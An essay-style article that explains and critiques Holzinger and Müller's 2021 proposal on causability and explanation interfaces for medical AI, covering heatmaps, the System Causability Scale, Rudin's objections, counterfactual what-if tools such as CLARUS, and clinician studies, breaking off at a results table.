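# Holzinger and Müller on Human–AI Interfaces for Explainable Medical AI

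## The 2021 article and the problem it addresses

"Toward Human–AI Interfaces to Support Explainability and Causability in Medical AI" is a 2021 article by Andreas Holzinger and Heimo Müller about how doctors can understand the results of artificial intelligence (AI). Holzinger and Müller propose that developers judge a medical AI system by how well its users understand its explanations as well as how often its answers are right. They also call for interfaces that let an expert ask why the system gave a result and what result a different input would have given. They motivate the proposal with a clinical case from cancer research.

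Holzinger and Müller call the quality they seek *causability*, roughly the extent to which an explanation gives a human expert causal understanding. They treat *explainability*, the other noun in the title, as a technical property of the system, provided by methods that show which inputs or parts of the model contributed to a result. Both terms differ from *explicability*, the name of a principle in European AI ethics.

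Holzinger, a computer scientist, headed the Human-Centered AI Lab at the Medical University of Graz in Austria. In *Human-centred artificial intelligence*, a profile in the Austrian Science Fund's magazine scilog, he recalls suggesting in a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University about ten years earlier that human intervention be added to AI applications. He met little interest because researchers at the time wanted everything to run automatically. His group's university page, *Medizinische Informatik, Statistik und Dokumentation*, gives his reason for wanting a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in the system's learning or decisions: experts can contribute experience, a sense of context and conceptual knowledge. Müller works at the same university's pathology institute, where diagnosis starts from tissue on slides. The two had already worked together on *Causability and explainability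 of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Holzinger, Langs and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the term causability.

The article appeared in a special issue on explainable AI of *Computer*, a magazine of the IEEE Computer Society. In the society's *Call for Papers*, the guest editors M. S. Raunak and Rick Kuhn asked how to tell that such a system is working correctly, which combinations of factors support a decision, and why the system did not take another action. Beebe (2025), a bibliography of the magazine, lists the article on pages 78–86 of volume 54, number 10. Other articles in the issue deal with financial fraud, robo-advisers, faults in chillers and the search for life on Mars. The article's title is the only one in the special issue that mentions medicine.

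### The black-box problem

Holzinger describes the problem at some length in *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*, a companion paper that he published alone in January 2021. The paper starts with a classifier for skin lesions that Sebastian Thrun's group at Stanford University presented in 2017. The classifier is a convolutional neural network, a layered program that learns its own image filters from examples. The Stanford group first trained it on 1.3 million images from ImageNet, a general collection of labelled pictures, and then on about 130,000 clinical images of roughly 2,000 diseases. It received only pixels and disease labels, with no explanation of what an irregular border is or why one might matter. Holzinger puts its average classification performance at 92 percent, on a par with dermatologists or better, though he does not specify the measure.

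The classifier is dated now, but it shows the difficulty. Suppose a dermatologist thinks a mole is harmless and the network labels it a melanoma. If a colleague disagreed with her, she could ask what he had seen and look at that spot again. The network gives her only a label and a score. Even if she can inspect its code and parameters, the parameters are millions of numbers, and reading them would not tell her which feature of the mole led to the result. A *black box* is a model whose route from input to output people cannot follow, even when they have its code and parameters. Pathology has the same difficulty. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* (Plass, Kargl and colleagues, 2023), a review co-written by Holzinger and Müller, describes the best-performing algorithms for image analysis as black boxes whose results often puzzle even their developers.

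A doctor may need an explanation even from a model that is usually right, because the model can be right for reasons that will not hold for the next patient. *Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog article from CHAI, a British research hub for causality in healthcare, gives the example of a brain-tumour classifier that turned out to rely on the eyeball. Good test scores cannot rule out a fault like this if the test scans share the same quirk as the training scans, and a doctor who sees only the classifier's label has no way to notice it.

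The usual remedy for image models is a *heatmap*, an overlay that marks the parts of an image that contributed most to the output. Holzinger's companion paper lists several ways to compute one. The simplest treats the network as a function *f* that turns pixel values *x*₁, *x*₂, … into a score, say for melanoma. For each pixel, software computes the derivative ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*, which is how fast the score changes when that pixel changes slightly, and then colours the pixels with the largest values. This takes little computation, since training the network already requires the same kind of calculation. Layer-wise relevance propagation instead divides the final score backwards, layer by layer, among the units that fed into it, until each pixel holds a share of the total. Because the first method measures sensitivity and the second measures shares of the score, they can produce different heatmaps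 for the same image and model.

Heatmaps are *post-hoc explanations*, which are computed afterwards for a model that wasn't designed to be understandable. Such explanations can be local, about one output, or global, about the model's overall behaviour. An *interpretable model*, by contrast, is designed so that people can follow it. The standard example is a small decision tree, which might check whether the patient is over 60, then whether a blood value exceeds some threshold, and so on. Anyone can trace the steps to its prediction. Holzinger also calls such models ante-hoc or glass-box models.

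If a heatmap highlights the whole mole, the dermatologist learns that the network's output depended on the mole and not, say, on a ruler lying next to it. This is useful, but she still cannot tell whether the colour, the border or the size made the difference, and those are the terms she would use to argue with a colleague.

Some work connects what a network has learned with medical concepts. Holzinger cites a group at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto that used a network to condense 840,000 small tiles, cut from images of tissue, into 512 numbers each. Some of these numbers correlated with structures that pathologists recognise and name. He counts this as one step towards results that people can retrace, which seems fair, though the correlation shows only that the information is present in the network, not whether a given diagnosis depended on it.

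### From explanation to understanding

Holzinger and Müller's argument begins at this gap. An explanation succeeds only if the recipient understands it, which depends as much on the person as on the software. In the companion paper, Holzinger attributes explainability to the machine and causability to the human, and he lists prior knowledge and expectations among the factors that affect whether a person understands an explanation. The same overlay may mean a lot to a pathologist who has looked at thousands of slides but very little to a family doctor. In the scilog profile, he concludes that explanations have to be adaptable because no single one will suit everyone.

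If the goal is understanding, researchers need a way to measure it. Holzinger and Müller borrow from usability research, which tests programs on users rather than relying on the designer's opinion that they are easy to use. Causability is meant to be a measure for explanations, as usability is for software, and in 2020 Holzinger and Müller had already published a questionnaire to assess it with André Carrington. Without such a measure, a developer who replaces one kind of heatmap with another has no grounds for calling the new one better except that it looks more convincing.

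The interface comes last because it is where the user receives the explanation. A heatmap is a fixed answer to a question the doctor may not have asked. In the companion paper, Holzinger gives examples from microscopy. An expert should be able to ask why the cells are smaller and closer together, and what would happen if they were slightly bigger. The second is a *what-if question*, which a static overlay cannot answer because it requires software that can recompute or search for an answer. He would also like the interface to add short sentences in medical vocabulary, since doctors have always explained things to one another in words. And he wants it to check continuously whether the user has understood. People can see confusion in each other's faces, so he expects emotion detection to become part of such systems. This is the most speculative idea in the paper. A frown may mean that the doctor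 has not understood the explanation, or that she understands it and disagrees.

Holzinger points out that the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had also stressed interactive "explanation interfaces". He and Müller add a link to measurement, judging an interface by how much it improves experts' understanding.

### Why not use models that people can follow?

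Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the assumption behind all of this, that hospitals will use black boxes and the task is to explain them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argues that where a mistake can ruin someone's life, developers should build an interpretable model from the start. A post-hoc explanation is a second, simpler account of what the first model does, and it must be wrong somewhere. If it agreed with the black box in every case, it could replace the black box. Rudin also criticizes heatmaps because they show where a network drew its information from but not how it used that information. Rudin denies that interpretability usually reduces accuracy, at least for data whose columns already mean something, such as age, diagnosis or blood pressure.

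Holzinger replies in a single sentence of the companion paper that following Rudin's advice is not an option, because "this would mean not to use the currently best performing methods".

This short reply to a long argument does not address the point about unfaithful explanations. It rests on the claim that interpretable models perform worse, but Holzinger does not compare a black box and an interpretable model on the same patients. His evidence is that the successes he has just described, the skin classifier and the Toronto tissue study, came from deep networks. These show that black boxes can do very well, but not how much worse an interpretable model would have done.

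The claim's plausibility depends on the kind of data, and there is good reason to doubt it for tables of patient records. Benjamin Letham, Rudin and two colleagues built a model that predicts strokes from a short list of if-then rules. It matched the most accurate machine-learning methods they tried and was about as readable as the scoring sheets doctors already used. One result does not settle the matter for every table, but it shows that a loss of accuracy is not inevitable. Holzinger seems less sure about this kind of data than his reply suggests. Later in the same paper, he recommends building decision trees from molecular and clinical features selected by experts, and using them as a benchmark for the reliability of black-box models. He adds that the accuracy of these trees still needs careful study. If so, the accuracy lost by choosing them over a black box is unknown and might be small.

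Rudin's position is harder to defend for images. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a decision tree that splits on the brightness of individual pixels would be neither accurate nor readable. The pixels must first be turned into features, which deep networks do very well. Plass and colleagues judged in 2023 that the best algorithms for analysing tissue images were black boxes. This supports Holzinger, although he and Müller helped to write the paper, and a ranking does not show how much better the black boxes were. Rudin's group has built interpretable networks that classify a picture by comparing patches of it with stored patches from the training examples, so that the comparison is itself the reason for the output. These networks came close to the accuracy of ordinary ones on photographs of birds, but I would not assume the same for tissue slides or skin lesions without a test.

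Holzinger himself also qualifies "best performing". In *The Next Frontier* (2021), he observes that the most powerful methods are hard to explain and lack robustness, so small changes in the input can cause errors. A network that performs best on images from the hospital that supplied its training data may lose its lead at another hospital with a different scanner or stain. Moreover, the benefit to the patient depends on the doctor's final decision. A doctor who can catch a slightly weaker model's errors by seeing its reasoning may do better than the same doctor with a stronger model whose output can only be accepted or rejected.

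Some critics question whether medical AI needs explanations at all. CHAI lists their reasons, including that current explanation techniques are inconsistent and unreliable, and that evidence-based medicine is empirical and does not always need to understand mechanisms. Doctors prescribe drugs that work in trials even when nobody knows quite how they work, and on this view they can use a well-tested classifier in the same way. The comparison has some force, but a trial measures a treatment's average effect in patients like those enrolled, while the dermatologist with the disputed mole has to decide whether this particular output is wrong.

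Neither Rudin's approach nor Holzinger's guarantees that she will understand what she gets. *Hyper-selective explainability* (2025) is a case study of a decision-support tool for cachexia, a severe wasting of the body that often accompanies cancer. The researchers showed clinicians an explanation made with SHAP, a post-hoc method that assigns each input feature a share of the prediction. Most of the clinicians had limited familiarity with the features, and only a minority, the specialists in nuclear medicine, said they could make meaningful use of them. The clinicians who met the patients could not use the explanation. An interpretable model built on the same features would presumably have had the same problem, because clinicians would still need to understand the features to follow its rules.

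## Causability: measuring whether an explanation is understood

Holzinger and colleagues based their 2019 definition of causability on usability. A usable product lets people reach their goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction, and they replaced the goal with causal understanding. Causability is the extent to which an explanation of a statement, such as a colleague's diagnosis or a classifier's label, gives a human expert a specified level of causal understanding while meeting the same three criteria. Any measurement of it applies to a stated context of use.

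An explanation counts as effective if its level of detail is adequate, efficient if it takes minimal time and effort, and satisfactory if it helps the expert make a decision. In ordinary usability testing, a program is effective when people use it to complete their task correctly. The definition of an effective explanation omits correctness, so an adequately detailed explanation could count as effective even if it misdescribes what the model did.

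The context matters because people explain things for different reasons. Doctors explain findings to one another, teachers explain them to students, and scientists derive them from general laws. Holzinger and colleagues consider only explanations between doctors, so an explanation is good enough if it would satisfy a colleague who already knows the field.

Holzinger and Müller call causability a property of a person, since understanding depends on what the person already knows. But they also propose it as a measure of how usable an explanation interface is, and a property of the person alone could not show that one interface is better than another. The definition makes more sense if causability is a relation between an explanation, a person and a situation.

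### The machine's model and the pathologist's

In *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020) express the argument in symbols. A statement is a function *s* = *f*(*r*, *k*, *c*), where *r* is a representation of some unknown fact about the patient, *k* is prior knowledge and *c* is context. For a pathologist, *k* includes tacit knowledge and *c* is the setting in which she decides. For a machine, the algorithm contains *k*, and *c* is the technical environment in which it runs. Both work from a model of the unknown fact, *m*ₕ for the human and *m*ₘ for the machine.

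Ideally the two models would coincide, and both statements would match the truth. In practice, doctors cannot always establish the true diagnosis, and human scientific models usually aim at causal mechanisms, while most machine-learning models rely on correlation. A colleague's explanation already refers to a human model, but a machine's explanation refers to *m*ₘ. Before anyone can score the causal understanding it gives, either the machine needs its own causal model or somebody has to define a mapping from *m*ₘ to *m*ₕ. Otherwise the software might correctly report that a unit deep in the network was highly active, which the pathologist could not use.

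The 2019 paper gives an example of *m*ₕ from one liver biopsy. The diagnosis was steatohepatitis, a fatty and inflamed liver, with mild scarring and a pattern that fits alcohol as the cause. An experienced pathologist was asked what was relevant in the slides and gave about a dozen findings. Fatty change affected an estimated 30 percent of the tissue area. Cells at the centre of the lobules, the small units that make up the liver, were swollen and contained Mallory-Denk bodies, clumps of abnormal protein. White blood cells surrounded most of these swollen cells.

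A heatmap could mark the swollen cells, but it could express little of the rest. Several findings are that something is normal or absent: the lobules have kept their architecture, the liver cells lie in regular plates one cell thick, and the inflammation has not spread beyond the portal fields, where blood vessels and bile ducts run. If a heatmap coloured one of those plates, the pathologist could not tell whether its regularity had counted for or against the diagnosis. The first entry on the list, ten portal fields fit for evaluation, concerns the amount of tissue rather than disease. The pathologist's general procedure puts the ideal number at ten to fifteen per slide, so a colleague can tell from the entry that there is enough tissue to judge. The pathologist also ends the diagnosis by asking whether the patient has a history of alcohol abuse, which nobody can tell from the image.

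The general procedure is much longer than the list. It starts with the naked eye, then moves to low magnification for the architecture and higher magnification for everything from bile ducts to cell nuclei. Holzinger and colleagues write that all these features contribute to a diagnosis with different weights and causal relations, which the expert has learned through training and experience. They do not specify the weights, and they leave a formal causal model of the expert's decision to future research.

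Concept attribution, which Plass and colleagues describe in their review, partly bridges the gap between the model's explanation and the pathologist's. It estimates how relevant human-defined concepts such as nuclear structure or cell division were to the prediction. The resulting explanation uses a pathologist's vocabulary but lacks the causal links between the terms. The pathologist's explanation is also uncertain. Holzinger and colleagues call the pathologist's list a post-hoc explanation and note that experts sometimes cannot explain their decisions, so the list may be tidier than the process that led to the diagnosis.

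### The System Causability Scale

The System Causability Scale, a questionnaire from 2020, doesn't require a finished mapping because it relies on users' own answers. It is modeled on the System Usability Scale, which John Brooke wrote at the Digital Equipment Corporation in 1986 and which consists of ten statements about a product. The System Causability Scale also has ten statements, and the user rates each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50.

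The table gives the statements in shortened form, with ratings from the scale's only trial in the 2020 paper and a second set of ratings invented to show the calculation.

| Statement | Framingham tool, one doctor | Heatmap of a mole, invented |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The data covered the known causal factors precisely enough | 3 | 2 |
| 2. I understood the explanations in the context of my work | 5 | 4 |
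| 3. I could change the level of detail | 5 | 1 |
| 4. I needed no support to understand them | 5 | 4 |
| 5. They helped me to understand causality | 5 | 2 |
| 6. I could use them with what I already know | 3 | 4 |
| 7. I found no inconsistencies between them | 5 | 3 |
| 8. Most people would learn to understand them quickly | 3 | 4 |
| 9. I needed no further references, such as guidelines | 4 | 2 |
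| 10. They arrived promptly and efficiently | 5 | 5 |
| Sum | 43 | 31 |
| Score (sum ÷ 50) | 0.86 | 0.62 |

In the trial, a single rater, a doctor from the Ottawa Hospital, applied the scale to the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from seven inputs, including age, smoking and blood pressure. Holzinger, Carrington and Müller present the result as an illustration, and with one rater it could hardly be more than that. The Framingham tool is also a familiar risk score with a few named inputs, very different from the image classifiers that prompted the proposal.

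If the dermatologist with the disputed mole gives the invented ratings in the last column, her score is 31/50 = 0.62. The lowest possible score is 0.20, since every rating is at least 1, and answering "neutral" throughout would give 0.60. The heatmap therefore scores slightly above neutral, even though she disagrees that it helped her understand causality.

This can happen because all ten statements count equally and only two of them, the first and the fifth, mention causes. A user who strongly disagreed with both and strongly agreed with the other eight would give a score of 42/50 = 0.84, almost the Framingham score. This is a serious weakness in a measure of causal understanding. Another weakness is that agreement is always favourable on the causability scale, so a person who strongly agrees with everything would give a perfect 1.0. The same person would give a middling score on Brooke's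 questionnaire, which alternates favourable and unfavourable statements.

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller mention as a different limitation that summing the ratings treats the steps between them as equal. The ratings have an order, but the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. The three authors describe the scale as a quick tool and announce an evaluation study in medicine.

Other researchers have since used the scale. Eleven pathologists, for example, filled it in after working with a prognostic tool for tongue cancer. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025) tried to validate it in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*. They translated it into Italian and asked 15 experts whether each statement was necessary. For each statement they computed a content validity ratio, (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2), where *N* is the number of experts and *n* the number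 who answered "necessary". Statements that scored below 0.49 were to be removed. The eighth, on whether most people would learn quickly, scored 0.08 and was removed. The fifth, on causality, was kept with 0.55, the lowest score among the remaining statements. However, the formula cannot yield 0.55 with 15 experts. Eleven "necessary" answers give 0.47, which would have failed, and 12 give 0.60. Perhaps some experts skipped the question.

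The statement closest to the scale's purpose was only narrowly kept. Attanasio and Mortezapour then checked the wording in interviews with five students. They caution that nobody has yet tested whether the Italian version gives stable results over time. Their procedure identifies which statements experts consider necessary, but it doesn't show that people with higher scores understand more.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, a December 2025 study of skin-disease classification, treats 0.68 as an average causability score and reports that almost all its expert groups scored at or slightly below it. The only average of this kind in the 2020 paper is 68 out of 100 for Brooke's usability scale, which starts at 0. On the causability scale, 0.68 means 34 points out of 50, which corresponds to 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. The study's results can't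 be called average or below average until someone has collected enough causability scores to know what the average is.

*EviGen* (2026) asked clinical reviewers to rate machine-written rationales using five statements taken or adapted from the causability scale. It left out the scale's two statements that mention causes. That may have suited the study, but the remaining statements are about clarity and convenience. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the designers of both scales, who wanted brevity rather than absolute validity.

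### When a clear explanation misleads

The main problem with a questionnaire about understanding is that people can be wrong about whether they have understood, and better statistics would not remove this problem. By contrast, a user's opinion is good evidence of usability, because finding a program easy to use is part of what usability means. The 2020 paper states that it measures the user's *perception* of an explanation's utility, but the definition of causability requires more than this.

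According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, Boris Babic and colleagues use the term "ersatz understanding" for the false impression that one understands a black box better after reading a post-hoc account of it. A user with this impression would presumably report in good faith that the explanation was clear.

Holzinger and Müller worked with Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues on *The Explainability Paradox* (2022), which used quantitative and qualitative methods to study how pathology professionals interpret and rate explanations. The task was Ki-67 quantification, in which a pathologist estimates the percentage of tumour cell nuclei that stain for a protein linked to cell growth. According to *Explainable AI*, a set of university lecture slides, 25 people answered the questionnaire: 12 consultants, 6 researchers, 4 pathologists in training and 3 technicians.

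Evans and colleagues evaluated five types of explanation: heatmaps, concept attribution, prototypes (typical examples of a class), counterfactuals (similar inputs that would have led to a different output), and trust scores, which mark where the model is uncertain. They concluded that developers of such explanations face dilemmas, and they proposed principles for safer designs. A sample of 25 people across four kinds of job can reveal ways people misread an explanation, but it is too small to establish how often each profession does so.

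Plass and colleagues, a group that includes most of the same researchers, cite this study to warn that ambiguous post-hoc explanations can unintentionally encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits one's existing belief. Suppose a pathologist already expects a high Ki-67 value. The software reports one, and the heatmap colours a crowded patch of nuclei. She reads her own reasoning into the patch, although the colour shows only that those pixels influenced the output. Her bias would raise the explanation's score on the causability scale, because she could use the explanation with what she already knew (statement 6) and found nothing inconsistent (statement 7).

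A deliberately deceptive explanation would also score well. Plass and colleagues point out that someone could foster unwarranted trust by attributing a decision to an acceptable feature that had nothing to do with it. If the true reason is a scanner artefact, a made-up reason that sounds medically sensible may well get higher ratings. The 2026 review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes the same danger in heatmaps that happen to match clinical intuition.

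Evidence also suggests that what doctors say about a system may not predict how they use it. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports on a 2020 talk by Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on machine learning for health. In the research she presented, experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from an AI. Yet they were as likely as novices, who trusted it more, to base their final decision on it. A questionnaire would have shown that the experts were suspicious of the advice, but not that it influenced their decisions.

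A test of understanding could measure behaviour instead. Researchers could give pathologists cases the model gets wrong, show the explanation to only half of the pathologists, and count how many errors each group catches. If the scale works, interfaces with higher scores should help people catch more errors. None of the uses of the scale described above establishes this link.

### The dispute over single predictions

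Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) take the worry further in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They argue that current methods are unlikely to produce trust, transparency or less bias when a doctor is deciding about an individual patient, because the user often cannot tell whether an explanation is sensible and has to rely on unsupported intuition. They see a use for explanations of a model's general behaviour, but they caution against making explainability a requirement for clinical use. They recommend rigorously validating the model on data from its own setting and from elsewhere.

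In her 2020 talk, Ghassemi cited an experiment in which people who could see a model's formula were less likely to catch its obvious errors than people who couldn't. If this carries over to medicine, it counts against interpretable models as well as heatmaps, because the formula accurately described how the model worked. But the participants were laypeople estimating the prices of flats. Doctors have more knowledge to check a prediction against, though they may also be busier.

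Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that the objection applies mostly to certain types of data, and they accept it for images. A doctor can recognize a kidney highlighted by a heatmap, but she cannot tell whether the model responded to the organ or to something else in the same place. In a health record, however, each input has a clear meaning. If the explanation singles out a patient's body-mass index and glucose level, a clinician may be able to judge whether the output is sensible. She can also weigh it against other evidence, as she already does when a scan suggests an infection and the blood tests do not.

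Holzinger and Müller argue that a model can have both validation and explanation, so there is no need to choose between them. A doctor who notices an odd reason in one case can report it, which may expose a fault that affects many patients. They recommend better interfaces and training to address confirmation bias. They also observe that researchers often misuse p-values, yet nobody considers this sufficient reason to abandon significance testing.

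The reply is convincing for records whose entries the clinician knows well. It would have helped less in the cachexia study, where most clinicians had limited familiarity with the features. It gives little support to heatmaps in pathology, the field of Holzinger and Müller's main examples, because Cinà and colleagues agree with Ghassemi about the problem there. To find out whether the model responded to the swollen cells or to something beside them, a pathologist needs a way to change one without changing the other.

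## How an expert would put what-if questions to a model

Holzinger's what-if questions are meant to give the pathologist that control. In the exchange Holzinger outlines in the companion paper, the pathologist first asks why the system gave its result, and it shows her the features that contributed most. She then changes one of them, for instance by making the cells slightly bigger, and the system recomputes the output. If the new output conflicts with what she knows about the disease, she gives the system a correction.

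Changing one feature, such as cell size, is difficult when a classifier takes an image as input, because no single number in the image represents that feature. The software must either produce an altered picture in which the cells are bigger and everything else looks the same, or use measurements that another program has taken from the slide. Cálem, Moreira and Jorge (2024), in *Intelligent systems in healthcare*, surveyed 42 explanation interfaces applicable to medical diagnosis and listed counterfactual explanations for images as a direction for future research. Measurements are easier to change, but they raise a different problem.

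### What stays fixed when one feature changes

Take an invented model with two inputs, the average diameter *d* of the cell nuclei in micrometres and the number *n* of nuclei per microscope field. If *p* is the probability that the tissue is malignant, the model computes

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −6 + 0.5*d* + 0.1*n*.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of malignancy, which is 0 when *p* is 0.50. For a patient with *d* = 7 and *n* = 20, the log-odds are −6 + 3.5 + 2 = −0.5, so *p* = 1/(1 + e^0.5) = 0.38. If the pathologist asks why, the software can report that diameter added 3.5 to the log-odds and the number of nuclei added 2.

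She then asks what would happen if the nuclei were slightly bigger. With *d* = 8 and *n* still at 20, the log-odds are 0 and the probability rises to 0.50. But a field has limited space, so if the nuclei in this tissue were larger, there might also be fewer of them. With *d* = 8 and *n* = 15, the log-odds are −6 + 4 + 1.5 = −0.5, and the probability is 0.38 again.

Both answers are correct for this model. The first isolates the effect of diameter in the formula, and the second gives the output for a more typical patient with larger nuclei. If the interface keeps *n* at 20 without showing that it has done so, she may conclude that the model gives size too much weight, when the software has described tissue she would never see under a microscope.

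In *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers on interfaces for health professionals and found what-if analysis in several systems, mostly for clinical diagnosis. They warn that blood pressure and heart rate often rise together, so a user who raises only one may get an inaccurate result. An interface could reduce this risk by listing the features it has held constant and offering to adjust the related ones.

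A user can also name an output and have the software search for the nearest counterfactual. In the invented example, the probability reaches 0.50 if *d* rises to 8 or if *n* rises to 25. Which change is smaller depends on how the software weights one micrometre against five nuclei, and a pathologist may disagree with that weighting.

### Questions about the model and questions about the disease

None of these answers shows how larger nuclei would affect the patient. Pathologists treat enlarged nuclei as a sign of cancer, but it doesn't follow that enlarging a nucleus would make a cell malignant. In *From What Ifs to Insights*, Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) distinguish causal inference, which estimates how an intervention would change an outcome in the world, from counterfactual explanation, which describes how a change in the input would change a given model's output. The correlations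 in that model may not match the real causes.

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, explained the predictions of a network that estimates a ward patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours. According to one counterfactual explanation, a patient would drop out of the top 5 percent of risk if heart rate, breathing rate and delivered oxygen were lower and blood pressure were higher. The model does behave this way, presumably because sicker patients receive more oxygen, but a nurse who turned down the oxygen as a result could harm the patient.

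In their 2019 paper, Holzinger and colleagues use a hierarchy by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which helps to classify such answers. Its first level is association, *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* in cases where someone observes *x*. Their medical example is what a pathologist can learn about a disease from a feature in a slide. The second level is intervention, *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*), the probability of *y* if someone brings *x* about in patients with characteristics *z*. Their example is whether a patient will be cured if the doctor recommends a treatment. The probability of a cure can then differ from the cure rate among patients who happened to receive the treatment, for example if doctors gave it mainly to the most seriously ill.

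The third level is the counterfactual, *P*(*y*ₓ | *x*′, *y*′). It is the probability that *y* would have occurred if *x* had, given that *x*′ and *y*′ actually occurred. Holzinger and colleagues ask whether the treatment cured the patient. Answering this requires estimating whether the same patient would have recovered without it.

A recomputed prediction is a full counterfactual about the model. If the software always gives the same output for the same input, running it again with *d* = 8 shows exactly what it would have produced. The prediction stays at the level of association when it is applied to the disease, because the 0.50 in the example at best estimates how often tissue with those measurements is malignant. The definition of causability requires causal understanding but doesn't specify whether the expert should understand the model or the disease, and this kind of what-if interface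 provides only causal understanding of the model. It can't answer Holzinger's own example of a "why" question, why the cells are smaller and closer together, because that question is about the tissue.

Experienced doctors may not make this distinction when they use an interface. Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 health professionals, including a nephrologist with 30 years of practice who wanted to vary the drugs and doses for a patient with hypertension and see the effect on blood pressure. This is a question about an intervention, and although an ordinary predictive model would still return a number, a trustworthy answer would need either evidence from trials or observational data and assumptions about why patients received different drugs.

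### Counterfactual paths and the reference tree

An expert can try only a few changes by hand. In the companion paper, Holzinger proposes that software generate many of them and arrange the results in a graph, with features as nodes and combinations of features as edges. He calls the result *counterfactual paths*. In the invented example, one path might go from nuclear diameter to the number of nuclei. The software would then build decision trees from the counterfactual classes and condense them into a single tree.

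The expert can read counterfactuals from this tree. She finds the leaf where her patient ends up, looks for a nearby leaf with a different label, and compares the conditions that lead to each. In Holzinger's version of the feedback step, she modifies the graph if a condition makes no medical sense.

His *reference decision tree*, the benchmark built from features that experts select, is meant to resemble a doctor's own decision process. Ideally, its leaves would fully reflect the automatically generated paths. The black box would then change its output under the same conditions that would change a doctor's mind.

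This ideal is doubtful. Holzinger notes that experts' decision paths capture only a subset of the features available to a model. If a black box predicts better because it uses the other features, it will disagree with the tree in some of the cases where it is most useful, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong. If the two always agreed, Rudin's argument would apply and the hospital would not need the black box. Comparing them is more useful for finding cases that an expert should examine.

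A doctor's decision path also differs from a counterfactual path. Holzinger describes a doctor's decision process as a series of decision nodes, where she chooses an action such as a test, and chance nodes, where the patient's response determines what happens next. Ordering a test is an intervention, whereas a counterfactual path consists of edits to a model's input.

*Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths* (Pfeifer, Krzyzinski and colleagues, 2023), which Holzinger co-authored, turns part of the idea into an algorithm. The algorithm picks a random sequence of features from a table of patients and, one feature after another, shuffles the values among the patients. After each shuffle it counts how many predictions have changed, and when enough have, it stores the sequence as a counterfactual path. Every link in a path of length *l* gets a weight of *k* −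 *l* + 1, where *k* is the maximum length, so shorter paths count for more. A feature's importance is the weight of the links leading to it, as a share of the total weight.

On a diabetes data set, shuffling glucose alone changed more than 20 percent of predictions on average, while shuffling features along a path through family history, glucose, body mass and age changed more than 40 percent. A doctor can learn from this which combinations of features the model depends on, which a ranking of single features would not show.

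The breast-cancer test is harder to interpret. Pfeifer and colleagues trained a model on 981 patients and 8,469 genes to recognise one subtype of the disease, then sampled 10,000 paths along a network of known protein interactions. Only 118 paths changed enough predictions to count. One of the three top-ranked genes, LAT, had an AUC of 0.49 by itself, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they conclude that LAT alone is not a sufficient marker. LAT may affect the model's predictions in combination with other genes, but its high rank is weak evidence that it is involved in the disease.

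In simulations where the relevant features were conditionally dependent, the algorithm matched the model's own importance scores better than SHAP, with mean correlations of 0.94 against 0.84 to 0.90. A simpler method that shuffles one feature at a time did about as well as the algorithm, though it needs the correct labels. The algorithm did slightly worse than SHAP when features were correlated. This is a significant weakness in pathology, because shuffling diameters between patients can produce the same implausible mixture of large and crowded nuclei as in the invented example.

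The algorithm describes a model's behaviour across a group of patients, so doctors can't yet use it to answer a question about one patient. Pfeifer and colleagues sketch an extension to individual patients. They tested the algorithm on data sets but not with doctors.

### CLARUS

The interface that Metsch, Saranti and colleagues, including Holzinger and Pfeifer, described in *CLARUS* (2024) came closer to the exchange. It works with graph neural networks, which take a network as input. Here, the nodes represent a patient's genes or proteins, and the connections represent interactions between them. One task, according to the survey *Explainable AI Methods for Multi-Omics Analysis* (2024), is to distinguish a common type of kidney cancer from other cancers.

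A user of CLARUS selects one of the prepared data sets and explores a patient's network, where relevance scores show which genes and interactions influenced the prediction. She can then delete or add nodes and connections and ask for a new prediction. If deleting a highly relevant protein leaves the output unchanged, she has reason to doubt the relevance score, or to suspect that the model can rely on other proteins.

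The result still describes only the model. Deleting a node leaves the values of the other nodes unchanged, but losing a protein in a living cell could alter the amounts of many others. Someone looking for a drug target would need a different kind of evidence.

CLARUS also lets the user retrain the whole model on the altered networks, which makes it the most literal version of Holzinger's feedback step. But after retraining, the user can no longer attribute a new output to the changed input alone, because the model has changed too. Its outputs may also change for patients she never looked at. An expert's correction can be mistaken, and a hospital would have to validate the model again before using it.

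According to the multi-omics survey, this kind of exploration improves users' causal understanding and trust. To establish that, researchers would have to compare experts who can edit the network with experts who see the same scores but cannot edit it.

### Tests with clinicians

Brown and colleagues compared counterfactuals with two other kinds of explanation in a study of 39 nurses and physicians. Each participant saw five synthetic patients whom the model had classified as high-risk. For each patient, they saw, in random order, a counterfactual, an if-then rule and an attribution explanation, which scores each measurement's contribution. They rated their agreement with statements about each explanation from −2 to +2.

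| Average result | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
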